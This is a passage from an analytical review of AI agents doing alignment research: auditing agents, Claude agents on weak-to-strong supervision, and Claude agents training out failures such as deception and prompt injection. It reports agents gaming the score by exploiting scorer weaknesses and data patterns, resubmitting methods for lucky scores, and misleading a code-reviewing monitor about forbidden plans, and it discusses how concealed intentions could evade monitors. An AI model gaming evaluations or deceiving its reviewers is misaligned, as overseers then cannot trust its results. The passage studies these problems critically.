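| Anthropic's investigator | Researchers set an open search | The agent | One long investigation, or many in parallel | A comparison with the implanted goal |
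| Petri | Researchers, in the seed | The auditor | One conversation per seed | The judge model, then a researcher |
| Sabotage audit | Researchers | The auditor, then a person choosing transcripts | About 2,100 transcripts and up to two hours of reading | A person |
| AuditBench investigator | Researchers set an open search | The agent, with a second model writing prompts in the scripted versions | 25,000 tokens | A model that knew the implanted behaviour |

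People chose the question in every case, so none of these systems shows whether an agent could set a research agenda. Only the two circuit rows compare an agent with a complete fixed pipeline that uses the same model.

OpenAI found that more capable models were better at the simplest task, writing explanations of neurons. The evidence that better models improve agents is less clear. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a successor to MAIA that replaced GPT-4V with the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It also let the agent write code more freely and reuse earlier results, so any improvement over MAIA could come from either the new model or the new design. Anthropic compared five auditors in Petri and couldn't say with confidence that any was best. Giving one auditor extra time to reason made it two to three times slower without a measurable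 benefit.

None of these studies compares an agent with a fixed pipeline on open-ended audits, as the circuit comparison did for circuits. Sheshadri and colleagues tested their tools without an investigator agent, and some tools that reliably produced evidence then failed to help the agent. But the model that judged whether the output pointed to the hidden behaviour already knew what that behaviour was, which makes clues much easier to recognise, so the result doesn't show that a pipeline would have done better. A fair test would run every tool in a fixed order, give all the output to a model that doesn't know the answer, and allow it the same ten guesses and as much computing power as the agent.

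## Claude agents on weak-to-strong supervision

Agents are easier to compare with simpler kinds of search when a program can score every attempt. This is possible in weak-to-strong supervision, the alignment problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. In 2026, a team of Claude agents worked on this problem for five days and far outscored two human researchers. The experimenters also tried giving the agents less freedom.

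### The problem and its score

OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced the problem in December 2023. People may one day have to supervise models much smarter than themselves, but nobody can run that experiment yet. As a substitute, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had small models supervise large ones. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers to a task, then have it label new examples. This is the weak teacher, and some of its labels are wrong.
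2. Train a large model, the student, on those labels alone.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the ceiling, an estimate of what the student could achieve with perfect supervision.

The score is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

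Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 64.6% of the time has recovered 4.6 of the 20 points between them, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that is right 79.4% of the time has recovered 19.4 points, so its PGR is 0.97.

A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot from pretraining. A model that can write complicated code probably has some grasp of whether a piece of code follows an instruction, so the labels only need to bring out that knowledge. But training also pushes the student to copy the teacher's mistakes. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the labels perfectly would do no better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much larger than the teacher, as its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*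 (2025) similarly concludes from theory that the teacher must be good to begin with and that the student should not train on the teacher's labels for too long.

The results in OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) depended heavily on the task. On language benchmarks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, ordinary training recovered about 25% of the gap. Adding a training term that increased the student's confidence in its own answers raised this to nearly 80%. When the task was to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap, and the extra term did not work.

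Calculating PGR requires correct answers, which nobody would have for work that people can't judge. So researchers have to find a method on tasks with known answers and hope it works on tasks without them. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why it might not. A future model will have been trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it may imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate a small model's errors. Today's student models have also been trained on examples of people doing these tasks well, while a superhuman model may have no examples of superhuman work to learn from.

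### Nine agents with a shared forum

Leike returned to the problem after he moved to Anthropic, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report he co-wrote with Wen, Qiu and others. They gave the problem to nine agents built on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. Both were small enough for a training run to take less than two hours.

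The agents worked on chat preferences, the type of task on which the 2023 methods had done worst. Their training examples came from two public collections, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test used other examples from those collections and some from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2. Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels from the agents' computers. An agent could submit its predictions to a remote server as often as it liked, and the server returned a PGR each time.

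Each agent had an isolated workspace, code for some existing methods, and a vague starting direction. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one direction was to use interpretability tools and another was to reweight the training data. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and copied each other's code. People had chosen the question, the data and the score, but the agents formed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments, interpreted the results and decided what to do next.

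The agents worked for five days, about 89 hours each and 800 hours in total, and their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Two of the researchers had previously reached 0.23 after seven days of work. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use.

This difference is very large, but the two groups had different tasks. The people tuned four methods from earlier papers, such as training only on the labels the teacher was confident about. The agents were free to invent new methods and started with the researchers' code. One of their methods, which scored 0.68, trains the student on the half of the examples that the teacher is most confident about, then on all of them at a lower learning rate. This is a modest change to a method the people had already tuned, so the large gain suggests that the human baseline left a lot of room for improvement.

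People had struggled to find new methods, though. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, had earlier used a very similar teacher with a student of 8 billion parameters. Its researchers tried new training objectives, relabelled the data and discarded doubtful examples, mostly without success. But they used different datasets, on which ordinary training may already have produced close to the best possible result.

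The agents also gamed the score. Some exploited accidental patterns in the data that made the teacher unnecessary, and others exploited weaknesses in the scoring system. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and the agents found new tricks after each fix. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight. Anthropic reports that the researchers detected and disqualified the entries that gamed the score.

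Even an honest agent could benefit from unlimited scoring, because it could keep whichever version happened to do best on the test. Burns and colleagues measured a mild form of this in 2023, when they found that using the correct answers just to decide when to stop training raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on chat preferences and 15 on language benchmarks. Repeated submissions might add more, but they are unlikely to explain most of a 74-point difference.

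### How one of the methods works

Wen and colleagues describe several discovered methods in detail. The one they call EM Posterior scored 0.78. It treats the teacher as an unreliable witness and estimates when to believe it:

1. Before any training, the strong model compares each pair of replies several times, with different wording and with the replies in both orders. For example, three wordings and two orders produce six judgements. Their average gives a starting probability that reply A is better, and their spread shows how stable the model's opinion is.
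2. A small statistical model estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of example. It uses the teacher's confidence, the strength and stability of the strong model's opinion, and whether the two agree. Since it has no correct labels, it looks for the error rates that best explain the labels the teacher actually gave.
3. Bayes' rule combines the starting probability with the teacher's label.
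4. The strong model trains on the resulting probabilities.
5. The trained student now has better opinions than the original model, so the program uses them to estimate the teacher's errors again and to revise the probabilities. It trains and revises twice in total.

Suppose the strong model gives a probability of 0.8 that reply A is better, but the teacher has chosen B. On examples like this, the teacher chooses B 70% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The probability that A is better is then

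(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.32 / 0.46 ≈ 0.70.

The student therefore learns that A is probably better, despite the teacher's label. If the teacher were much more reliable on such examples, choosing B 95% of the time when B is better and 5% when A is, the probability would fall to 0.17 and the student would learn to choose B. (These numbers are invented.)

The method's weakness is that it relies on the strong model being less confident when it is wrong. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) identifies a failure in which a strong model becomes confidently wrong on examples in the teacher's blind spots. If that happened here, the calculation could replace correct labels with wrong ones.

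All the steps in EM Posterior use familiar statistics. Wen and colleagues describe some of the agents' other ideas as alien, including Overlap Density, which scored 0.75. It keeps the half of the training examples whose labels best fit how the strong model internally groups similar text. This idea also has human precedents. EleutherAI, for example, had used the strong model's internal representations to find suspicious labels, although it discarded far fewer examples and combined the signals differently. The agents may have been more original in how they combined and tested ideas than in the ideas themselves.

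The agents spent days trying to raise their scores. Their methods became more complex early on, but later the scores kept rising while complexity stayed about the same. Wen and colleagues say that the agents usually removed components to see whether they mattered.

### Other tasks and a production model

To see whether the ideas were useful beyond chat preferences, Wen and colleagues applied two of them to checking mathematical answers and code. They could adjust the settings for the new tasks but not add or remove parts of the method.

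| Method | PGR on chat preferences | PGR on mathematics | PGR on code |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' best | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| The runner-up | Not stated | 0.75 | Below 0 |

The best method's result on mathematics is the strongest evidence that the agents had made a real discovery. Its score on code was much lower, but still double that of the best human-tuned method. The second-best method made the student worse than its teacher on code because it relied on the student's untrained judgement, which was poor for that task.

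Tests on harder examples from the same field would have been less informative. When Wen and colleagues tested methods on harder mathematics and coding problems, some that exploited accidental patterns kept their high scores because the harder problems contained the same patterns. The researchers recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

Wen and colleagues also tried EM Posterior on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The strong model's probabilities were too close to 0.5 to correct the teacher. In the earlier example, if the strong model gave a probability of 0.52 instead of 0.8 that A was better, Bayes' rule would return 0.38, so the teacher's choice of B would stand. The researchers suspect that letting the model reason before answering could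 have moved its probabilities further from 0.5.

The technical report identifies the method behind the disappointing production result as EM Posterior, which scored 0.78. Anthropic's summary describes the tested method as the agents' most effective, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this, but the best method scored 0.97. Nobody has reported a production test of that method.

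Anthropic chose this problem partly because a general solution could help automate the rest of alignment research. If a weak supervisor could reliably train a strong model, people might train agents to judge work that has no automatic score, such as the plan for a research project. That would require a method that works on new tasks without correct answers to check it against, and the code and production results show that the agents were far from finding one.

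### How much freedom helped

Wen and colleagues compared several ways of organising the agents, but only the comparison of starting directions was a full-scale experiment. They drew the other comparisons from development logs and say they did not validate these findings at full scale.

| Comparison | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Different starting directions or none | Directions led to faster progress and a higher final score | One team of nine agents for each |
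| No set workflow or a fixed one | The fixed workflow did worse | Development logs |
| Ideas proposed during the work or in advance | Ideas from a list written in advance did much worse | Development logs |
| An agent or an evolutionary program choosing the next idea | Wen and colleagues favour the agent | Development logs, mostly argument |
| Findings copied to each agent's files or available by search | Copied files worked best | Development logs |

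Without starting directions, the agents soon converged on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. Starting directions prevented most of this convergence. Wen and colleagues sorted the ideas into eleven families and used entropy to measure how widely the agents were spread across them. The entropy would be log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits if nine agents all worked in different families, but only 0.9 bits if six worked on self-training and three on another family.

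According to Anthropic, the agents without directions still reached almost three times the human baseline, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on directions. Each arrangement had only one team, so luck may explain some of the difference between the arrangements. The nine agents in a team also shared their findings, so they don't count as nine independent trials.

The fixed workflow required the agents to propose an idea, write a plan, write code, run a quick check, train the model and analyse the results. Its main fault was that it sent every idea to full training. An agent that could choose its own steps would first run a small experiment to test the idea's central assumption. This is a plausible explanation for the workflow's poor results, but researchers could also add that step to the workflow. The logs show that this workflow was bad, but not that agents need to design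 their own.

The ideas written in advance are a better test of whether a model could supply all its ideas at once. Claude wrote a large pool of specific proposals, which the agents then carried out. Many proposals were variations on the same few themes, and many that sounded convincing did not work. More rounds of sampling and debate made the pool more varied but did not solve the problem. An agent that proposes ideas as it goes can drop a bad one after the first discouraging result. A fixed loop that returns each result to the model and prompts it for another idea can do the same, but Wen and colleagues don't report a comparison with such a loop.

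An evolutionary program comes close to such a loop. It keeps a collection of ideas, changes the promising ones and selects them by their scores. Wen and colleagues object that its only feedback is the score, so it may abandon a good idea when a training run fails because the updates become too large. The agent can read the training log, find the cause, change a setting and run the experiment again. They say this can happen but don't report how often it rescued a run or how much that added to the final score.

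*AIRA_2* (2026) provides some outside support for this. Its agent appeared to tell a bad method from a good one that needed more training. On a task about predicting molecular properties, it scaled up an approach that a greedier system would probably have dropped, and won a bronze medal on a benchmark of machine learning competitions. This case study was chosen to illustrate good behaviour. The agent also combined one solution with a much weaker one to borrow a useful technique, as an evolutionary search does, so a laboratory can use both evolution and diagnosis.

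Diagnosing a failed run does not require an agent, because a scaffold could send every training log to a question-answering model along with the code and the score. The agent's advantage is that it can decide which log, prediction or internal measurement to examine more closely, which matters most when there is too much material to send.

On *FML-bench* (2025), an earlier set of machine learning research tasks, two systems designed to give a model's search more structure did better than Claude Code, a general coding agent, and explored a wider range of ideas. Models have improved since then, and a stronger model may need less of this structure, but the result is a reason not to generalise from the development logs.

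### Can diversity replace taste?

Wen and colleagues use their results to question whether automated researchers need taste, if taste means only choosing directions that turn out well. They say a diverse set of ideas might be enough. Anthropic similarly suggests that running many cheap experiments might make up for a lack of taste.

Agents can make up for weaker judgement by making more attempts. Suppose an expert chooses a successful direction 30% of the time and an agent does so only 5% of the time. Seven independent attempts give the agent about a 30% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.95⁷). That many attempts is practical when a training run takes two hours, but when each attempt takes a month on a large computing cluster, the expert's judgement is very valuable. The attempts also have to be different, since seven versions of the same bad idea will probably all fail.

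The agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail, so following the researchers' taste would have ruled out some useful work. Taste may also favour elegance. Wen and colleagues give the example of estimating the probability that each label is correct, which sounds elegant but might do worse than simple self-training. Yet EM Posterior, the idea they took to production, is an elegant method of this kind.

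Other studies partly support the idea that diversity helps. In *FML-bench*, among systems that used the same language model, those that explored more widely tended to do better. But when different language models were used in the same system, diversity did not determine which did best. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Audran-Reiss and colleagues in which the diversity of an agent's ideas predicted its performance in machine learning competitions. These are correlations, and a better agent might both explore more widely and carry out its ideas more competently.

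*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) found that AI-generated ideas were less diverse than human papers in the same research areas, scoring 0.554 on its measure of breadth against 0.599. Ideas from different language models scored only 0.570, so using several models would probably not close the gap. In the Claude experiment, people supplied much of the diversity by assigning the nine starting directions. Choosing nine directions worth trying requires some taste, even if each is vague. However, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* found no benefit from human guidance on other alignment problems.

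The large pool of ideas written in advance did much worse, which is evidence against relying on volume alone. It did worse partly because the agents were committed to ideas that early results would have given them reason to drop. Deciding to drop an idea is also a form of taste, though a modest one when a score arrives within hours. The claim that diversity can replace taste is most convincing for choosing among experiments that need few resources and have a trustworthy score. It has little bearing on choosing the problem or inventing the score, which people did here. Wen and colleagues expect the bottleneck to move to designing evaluations, and deciding what those should measure will take good judgement. Taste in open-ended research, where no score exists, is a separate problem.

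### What the experiment didn't compare

The experiment shows that nine agents with a lot of freedom can make rapid progress on a problem that can be scored automatically. It doesn't show how much of that progress required agents, because it didn't compare them with a simpler search given the same budget.

The simplest control would leave the human-designed methods alone and tune their settings with a standard search program. This could be a strong competitor. *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (2026) compared such programs with language-model agents at improving the training of a small language model. With a fixed computing budget, the standard programs did better when both chose from the same list of settings. Letting the agents rewrite the code narrowed the gap but didn't close it, even with Claude Opus 4.6, the model behind the nine agents. The agents had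 trouble keeping track of the results of earlier trials. The best results came from a hybrid in which a language model proposed some of the trials and a standard program proposed the rest.

A fair comparison also requires the same starting point. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?* (2026) examined a language model that recommended settings for models trained on tabular data. Almost all of the language model's apparent speed at finding good settings came from the default settings it started with. A standard search that started from the same defaults caught up within a few trials and then overtook it. The nine Claude agents started from working code, so a competing method should start from that code too.

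Tuning can't produce a new method like EM Posterior, so another control would have Claude write new methods without managing the research. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) tests the simplest version, which generates many programs independently, runs them all and keeps the best. A slightly more complex version shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, regardless of score.

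A fixed pipeline can also use the scores. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026), a language model proposes ideas, an automated system turns them into code and runs them, and an evolutionary program selects among them. With two Claude 4.5 models, the system successfully ran over 90% of the ideas for training a language model from scratch. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which describes the same approach, reports that within ten rounds the search found a post-training recipe that beat a standard reinforcement learning method. This was a different problem, so the result can't be compared with 0.97. But it shows that the control is practical, and Wen and colleagues could run it on their problem with the same nine directions, computing time and number of scores.

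The comparison with humans should also use equal budgets. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days would put in 112 hours, compared with the agents' 800. At $100 an hour, $18,000 would pay for 180 hours of a researcher's time with nothing left for computing, so the agents may well be cheaper. But the people in the experiment were tuning existing methods. A better test would give researchers the same $18,000, let them invent new methods and score their results as often as they like, and provide Claude as an assistant that answers questions and writes code but lets them choose the experiments.

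## Claude agents that train away known alignment failures

The nine agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision had one problem and one score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner's August 2026 paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, reported on Claude agents that worked on ten problems, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. The revised version is titled *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*.

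A separate team of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each team had to find a way to train the failure out of a small open model. For each failure, the researchers chose a model with 2 to 7 billion parameters that had plenty of room to improve.

### One iteration

Before a team started, four agents running a smaller Claude model searched the literature and wrote a shared survey. Its entries were short guides to reproducing each method. The five agents then repeated the same cycle:

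1. The agent reads the survey, a leaderboard of what the team has tried, and its own memory file. It searches the web and ranks a few candidate methods.
2. It writes up its first choice as a short paper with the reasons, related work, training objective, data and settings. The system freezes this text before training, so the agent can't change its reasons to fit the result.
3. It submits its code. One monitor, also running Claude Opus 4.8, checks that the method uses no benchmark data and no training text from Claude or any other stronger model. A second monitor rejects code that does something different from what the paper describes.
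4. The approved program trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model on test data that the agents can't open. The agent posts the score and code to a shared forum.

Without the rule against using a stronger model's text, Claude could write a few thousand honest answers for the small model to copy, a method that would not help align a model as capable as Claude.

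The winning method for reducing sycophancy used activation steering, which changes a model's internal state as it writes. The agents steered a copy of the model away from the pattern associated with agreeing, then trained the original to match the steered copy's answers.

The winning method for training away deception used pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. One prompt might say that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the other that it is Canberra. The model had to correct the first and continue from the second. This was meant to keep it from learning to contradict true statements as well as false ones.

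### How the score works

For each benchmark, the evaluator calculates how much of the distance between the untrained model and a perfect score the training has closed:

closed = (trained − untrained) / (1 − untrained).

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was the geometric mean of their results. For *k* benchmarks, this is

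(*c*₁ × *c*₂ × … × *c*ₖ)^(1/*k*).

Methods were scored by the geometric mean of the share of the gap they closed on each benchmark, so the agents had to improve results on every benchmark to score above 0. For example, a method that closed 0.5, 0.4 and 0 of the gap on three benchmarks would score 0, while one that closed 0.3 on all three would score 0.3, even though both have an ordinary average of 0.3. A method that made any benchmark result worse also scored 0. The evaluator rejected methods that significantly harmed the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

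The best accepted methods closed the following shares of the gap:

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says under pressure what it knows to be false | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the data it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
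| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful actions for a needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives way to a user's stated belief | 26% |

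The percentages don't show which failure is easiest to fix, because the models and benchmarks differed.

The agents needed several benchmarks to find methods that generalized. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes a team that received only one benchmark for prompt injection. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but 2% on a second one and −12% on a third. Three more teams, each with a single benchmark for harmful requests, produced methods that had almost no average effect on the benchmarks they hadn't seen. People selected the benchmarks, so the agents' success depended partly on human judgement about what to measure. People also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each benchmark, and gave the agents a one-line hint on how to improve each score.

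### Held-out benchmarks, audits and larger models

For each of the ten failures, the top method on the leaderboard beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents had never seen. These benchmarks tested the same kind of failure in new circumstances. For example, the one for prompt injection involved a model using tools.

For each failure, Chen and colleagues then chose the leading method with the best held-out score and applied it to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, where it still worked. Even the largest of these models was small, at 14 billion parameters. Some came from a different developer, which makes it less likely that the agents had exploited a quirk of one model.

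Audits with Petri, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving, were a stricter test because nobody had used them to choose the method. The trained models did better than the untrained ones on almost every failure and conversation length, but the size of the improvement varied a lot. Petri's judge rated the worst behaviour in each conversation from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The winning method for prompt injection lowered the average from 8.7 to 2.1, or 86% of the way to 1. The winning method for deception lowered the average only from 7.5 to 5.7, or 28% of the way, even though it had closed 82% of the gap on the benchmarks.

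Higher leaderboard positions also brought diminishing returns. A deception method from the middle of the leaderboard scored 5.4 in the audit, about the same as the winner. For prompt injection, the middle method scored 2.5 and the winner 2.1. This comparison covers only four methods for each of two failures, so it can't show where the gains level off. But it suggests that much of the later work improved benchmark scores more than the model's behaviour.

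The training also made the models worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The winning method for reward hacking, which had the highest safety score, lowered arithmetic accuracy by 10 points. The evaluator accepted these methods because its tests were large enough to rule out a collapse in ability but too small to reliably detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

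### Thirty ideas from 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers to propose training methods under the same rules. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and could use AI to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The team implemented each idea and trained the model three times.

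The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven alignment failures. The gap was smallest on deception, where the agents scored 82% and the best human idea scored 68%. On jailbreaks, the agents scored 67% and the best human idea scored 10%. None of the nine human ideas for reward hacking and social bias scored above zero.

The comparison favoured the agents in two ways. The researchers never saw a score, so they couldn't fix an idea that failed on one benchmark, and a single failure reduced the whole score to zero. The agents' figure was also the best of about 150 scored methods. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points (an invented figure), the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. That would not explain the result on jailbreaks, but it would account for more than half of the 14-point difference on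 deception.

Five agents working in parallel took an average of 6.4 hours to pass the best human idea. They needed 9.7 hours on deception and 14.5 on jailbreaks, so their early ideas were often no better than the best human ones. On deception, the best human idea and the winning method were both based on training the model on its own honest answers so that pressure would not change them. The agents' main advantage was probably that they could test an idea, see what went wrong and try again.

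The agents could do this cheaply, since each used about $4 an hour in model costs, while each researcher was paid $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, not counting the GPUs, which is less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time. A fairer experiment would compare the human ideas with the agents' first proposals, before either group had seen a score. Chen and colleagues don't treat their comparison as direct, but they see it as support for having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results.

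### Human directions and published ideas

The researchers also tested whether the human ideas were useful as starting points, and found that agents given one reached similar scores to agents that chose their own direction. They ran 30 new searches of each kind. Agents given a human idea had to implement it faithfully first, but could then change or abandon it.

Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. On jailbreaks, these teams explored more widely at first, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the gap was well within the margin of error.

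Starting directions had seemed to help in the weak-to-strong experiment. The difference in this study may be due to chance, or to the literature survey, which gave the agents plenty of human ideas whether or not they also received a starting direction. Chen and colleagues tested whether a person needs to choose the direction when the agents can already read published research. They acknowledge that they didn't test whether human ideas help at all.

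The agents relied heavily on that literature. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. For power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In two extra searches, the agents could train a model with a proposed method only if a judge model rated the proposal as surprising. The winning methods scored at least as well as the earlier winners. In audits, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was less safe.

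Agents did better when they could choose the type of training. In one set of runs on sycophancy, the researchers allowed only ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, and the agents closed at most 6% of the gap, compared with 26% when they could use any method. There was only one run of each kind, but the difference is large.

When a failure is well studied, other researchers have already made many of the judgments that require research taste. They have identified the problem, built ways to measure it and published methods that partly work. The agents still had to choose and combine these methods, but they didn't have to decide that sycophancy was worth studying.

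### Attempts to cheat

A monitor read the agents' full records, including their written reasoning, and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) as attempts to cheat. About two thirds of these resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The others tried to imitate a benchmark's format or to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan, and a few did both. None of the 39 became a winning method. This count includes only the cheating that the monitor could detect, and the agents often stated their intentions openly in their reasoning. A model that concealed its intentions might be much harder to catch.

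Some methods can raise a safety score without breaking any rule. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* describes two searches, each lasting a week, in which twelve agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission reached 48 points, but the evaluator rejected it because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best accepted submission reached 22. Most of the rejected submissions failed the same refusal check, which existed only because the researchers had anticipated the problem.

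### Training a stronger Claude model

In the experiments on small models, the agent was far more capable than the model it trained. A company that wants AI to align its successors would need a weaker model to train a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 was slightly weaker, scoring 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, compared with 158 for the early version of Opus.

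The agent could create training data but not new training methods. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 solutions. The best used about 2,400 examples from simple templates and public datasets. It closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on a Petri audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8.

This is an impressive result for so little data, but the agent had spent the 60 hours improving the same audit score that the comparison uses. Chen and colleagues report no held-out test for this run. The agent also started from an early version that had already received some alignment-related training. The two-point difference in capability is small, so the experiment provides little evidence about supervising a much stronger model.

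### How the claims changed

The first title said that automated researchers can "reliably" mitigate alignment failures. The revised title drops "reliably" and covers only well-characterized failures. The blog version by Chen and colleagues also argued that this work was comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". The revision refers to benchmarks and evaluations that people specify in advance, which is more accurate because people chose the benchmarks and language models graded many of the answers. The revised abstract also clarifies that the human ideas were one-shot proposals. The main results are the same in both versions.

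Anthropic's public summary makes stronger claims. It says that Claude found fixes for all ten failures "without degrading capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with the drops in instruction-following. It also highlights that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while human researchers closed 20%. The 85% is the average of the agents' best results over several runs, but the 20% is the average of all six human ideas. The agents' best method closed 82% of the gap, compared with 68% for the best human idea.

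The summary calls the training data for Opus 4.8 about 15,000 times more efficient than Anthropic's production procedure. But that procedure has to prepare a model for general use, which involves much more than fixing these ten failures. The research paper makes a milder comparison with published training methods for open models, which used roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much data. Anthropic acknowledges that the failures were narrow and that the training may have harmed unmeasured abilities.

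### A long search made of short sessions

The teams worked for up to two days, but each iteration began in a fresh session. The 50 agents produced 1,601 methods, or about 32 each, so an average iteration took at most an hour and a half. The memory file recorded what the agent had tried, the leaderboard showed which methods had worked, and the forum contained the code. An agent near the end of the search could therefore improve the team's best method without remembering how the team had found it.

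Ought's relay programmers also had to continue from notes, and they mostly failed. One difference is that they had to understand unfinished reasoning before they could add to it. The Claude agents inherited finished experiments with working code and a score, so they could start from the best one even if the notes were poor. External memory works well for this kind of research because each attempt is complete and easy to compare with the others. A vague suspicion about a strange result would be harder to pass on.

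The evidence on which records mattered is weak. On sycophancy, a team without the forum closed 17% of the gap, compared with 23% for the full system. In another comparison, run without internet access, the result was 21% without the literature survey and 29% with it. The researchers ran each arrangement only once in these comparisons, and repeated runs of the same arrangement differed by more than these amounts. They didn't test the system without its memory files, or with agents that kept one session open for two days. The experiment shows that good results on these problems don't require a continuous session, but it doesn't show whether one would have improved them.

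Longer searches also had diminishing returns. On average, a run reached about 80% of its final score in the first quarter of its attempts. In the week-long search on the 72-billion-parameter model, the winning method appeared on about the fourth day, and none of the next 112 submissions beat it.

This arrangement leaves less of the long-term planning to the model than the word "researcher" implies. People wrote the goal in a briefing they could read and edit, and a scaffold started each new attempt. The model needed initiative mainly within one iteration, to choose a method and get the code working. A scaffold could go further by giving a question-answering model the survey, leaderboard and notes, and prompting it for the next training program. Chen and colleagues didn't compare their agents with such a system. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the main fault of the fixed workflow was that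 it sent every idea to full training. That would matter less here because training takes only 30 minutes.

Short sessions did not remove the incentive to cheat. An agent can mislead a reviewer just to get a higher score on its current attempt, even if it has no goal that lasts for days.

Chen and colleagues expect some harder failures to appear only after a model has worked for days. Measuring such a failure might take many runs of that length, so a team could no longer test 150 methods in a weekend and would need more research taste.

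## Open-ended research questions given to agents

The Claude agents that trained away known failures got a score for each attempt, so they could drop a bad idea almost as soon as they tried it. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents no such score. They gave agents the central question of an unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to review the result, a method they call shadow evaluation. The agents couldn't look up the answer, and the reviewers had already spent months on the question.

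### Two unpublished papers

Both papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. The first, Personas, came partly from the UK AI Security Institute and is alignment research. Language models have stable patterns of behaviour that affect, among other things, how readily they hack rewards during training. The question was whether people can break these patterns down into traits and control each trait by changing the model's weights. For example, fine-tuning a model to be more cheerful and subtracting the original weights from the new ones gives a direction for cheerfulness. The agent had to produce a method of this kind and test whether the directions worked independently and in combination, and whether they changed some behaviour it hadn't trained for.

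The second paper, TabPFN, was about models that make predictions from tables of data, such as patient records. These models lose accuracy without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that detects a serious loss of accuracy without access to the right answers, and that does not go off when the data change harmlessly.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. Each had six days, including a one-day extension, along with $3,000 for model use, GPU time, its own computer and access to the web. It could delegate work to other copies of the model and send drafts to AI reviewers. People fixed a bug in the scaffold and asked for a more readable rewrite, but gave no advice about either research question.

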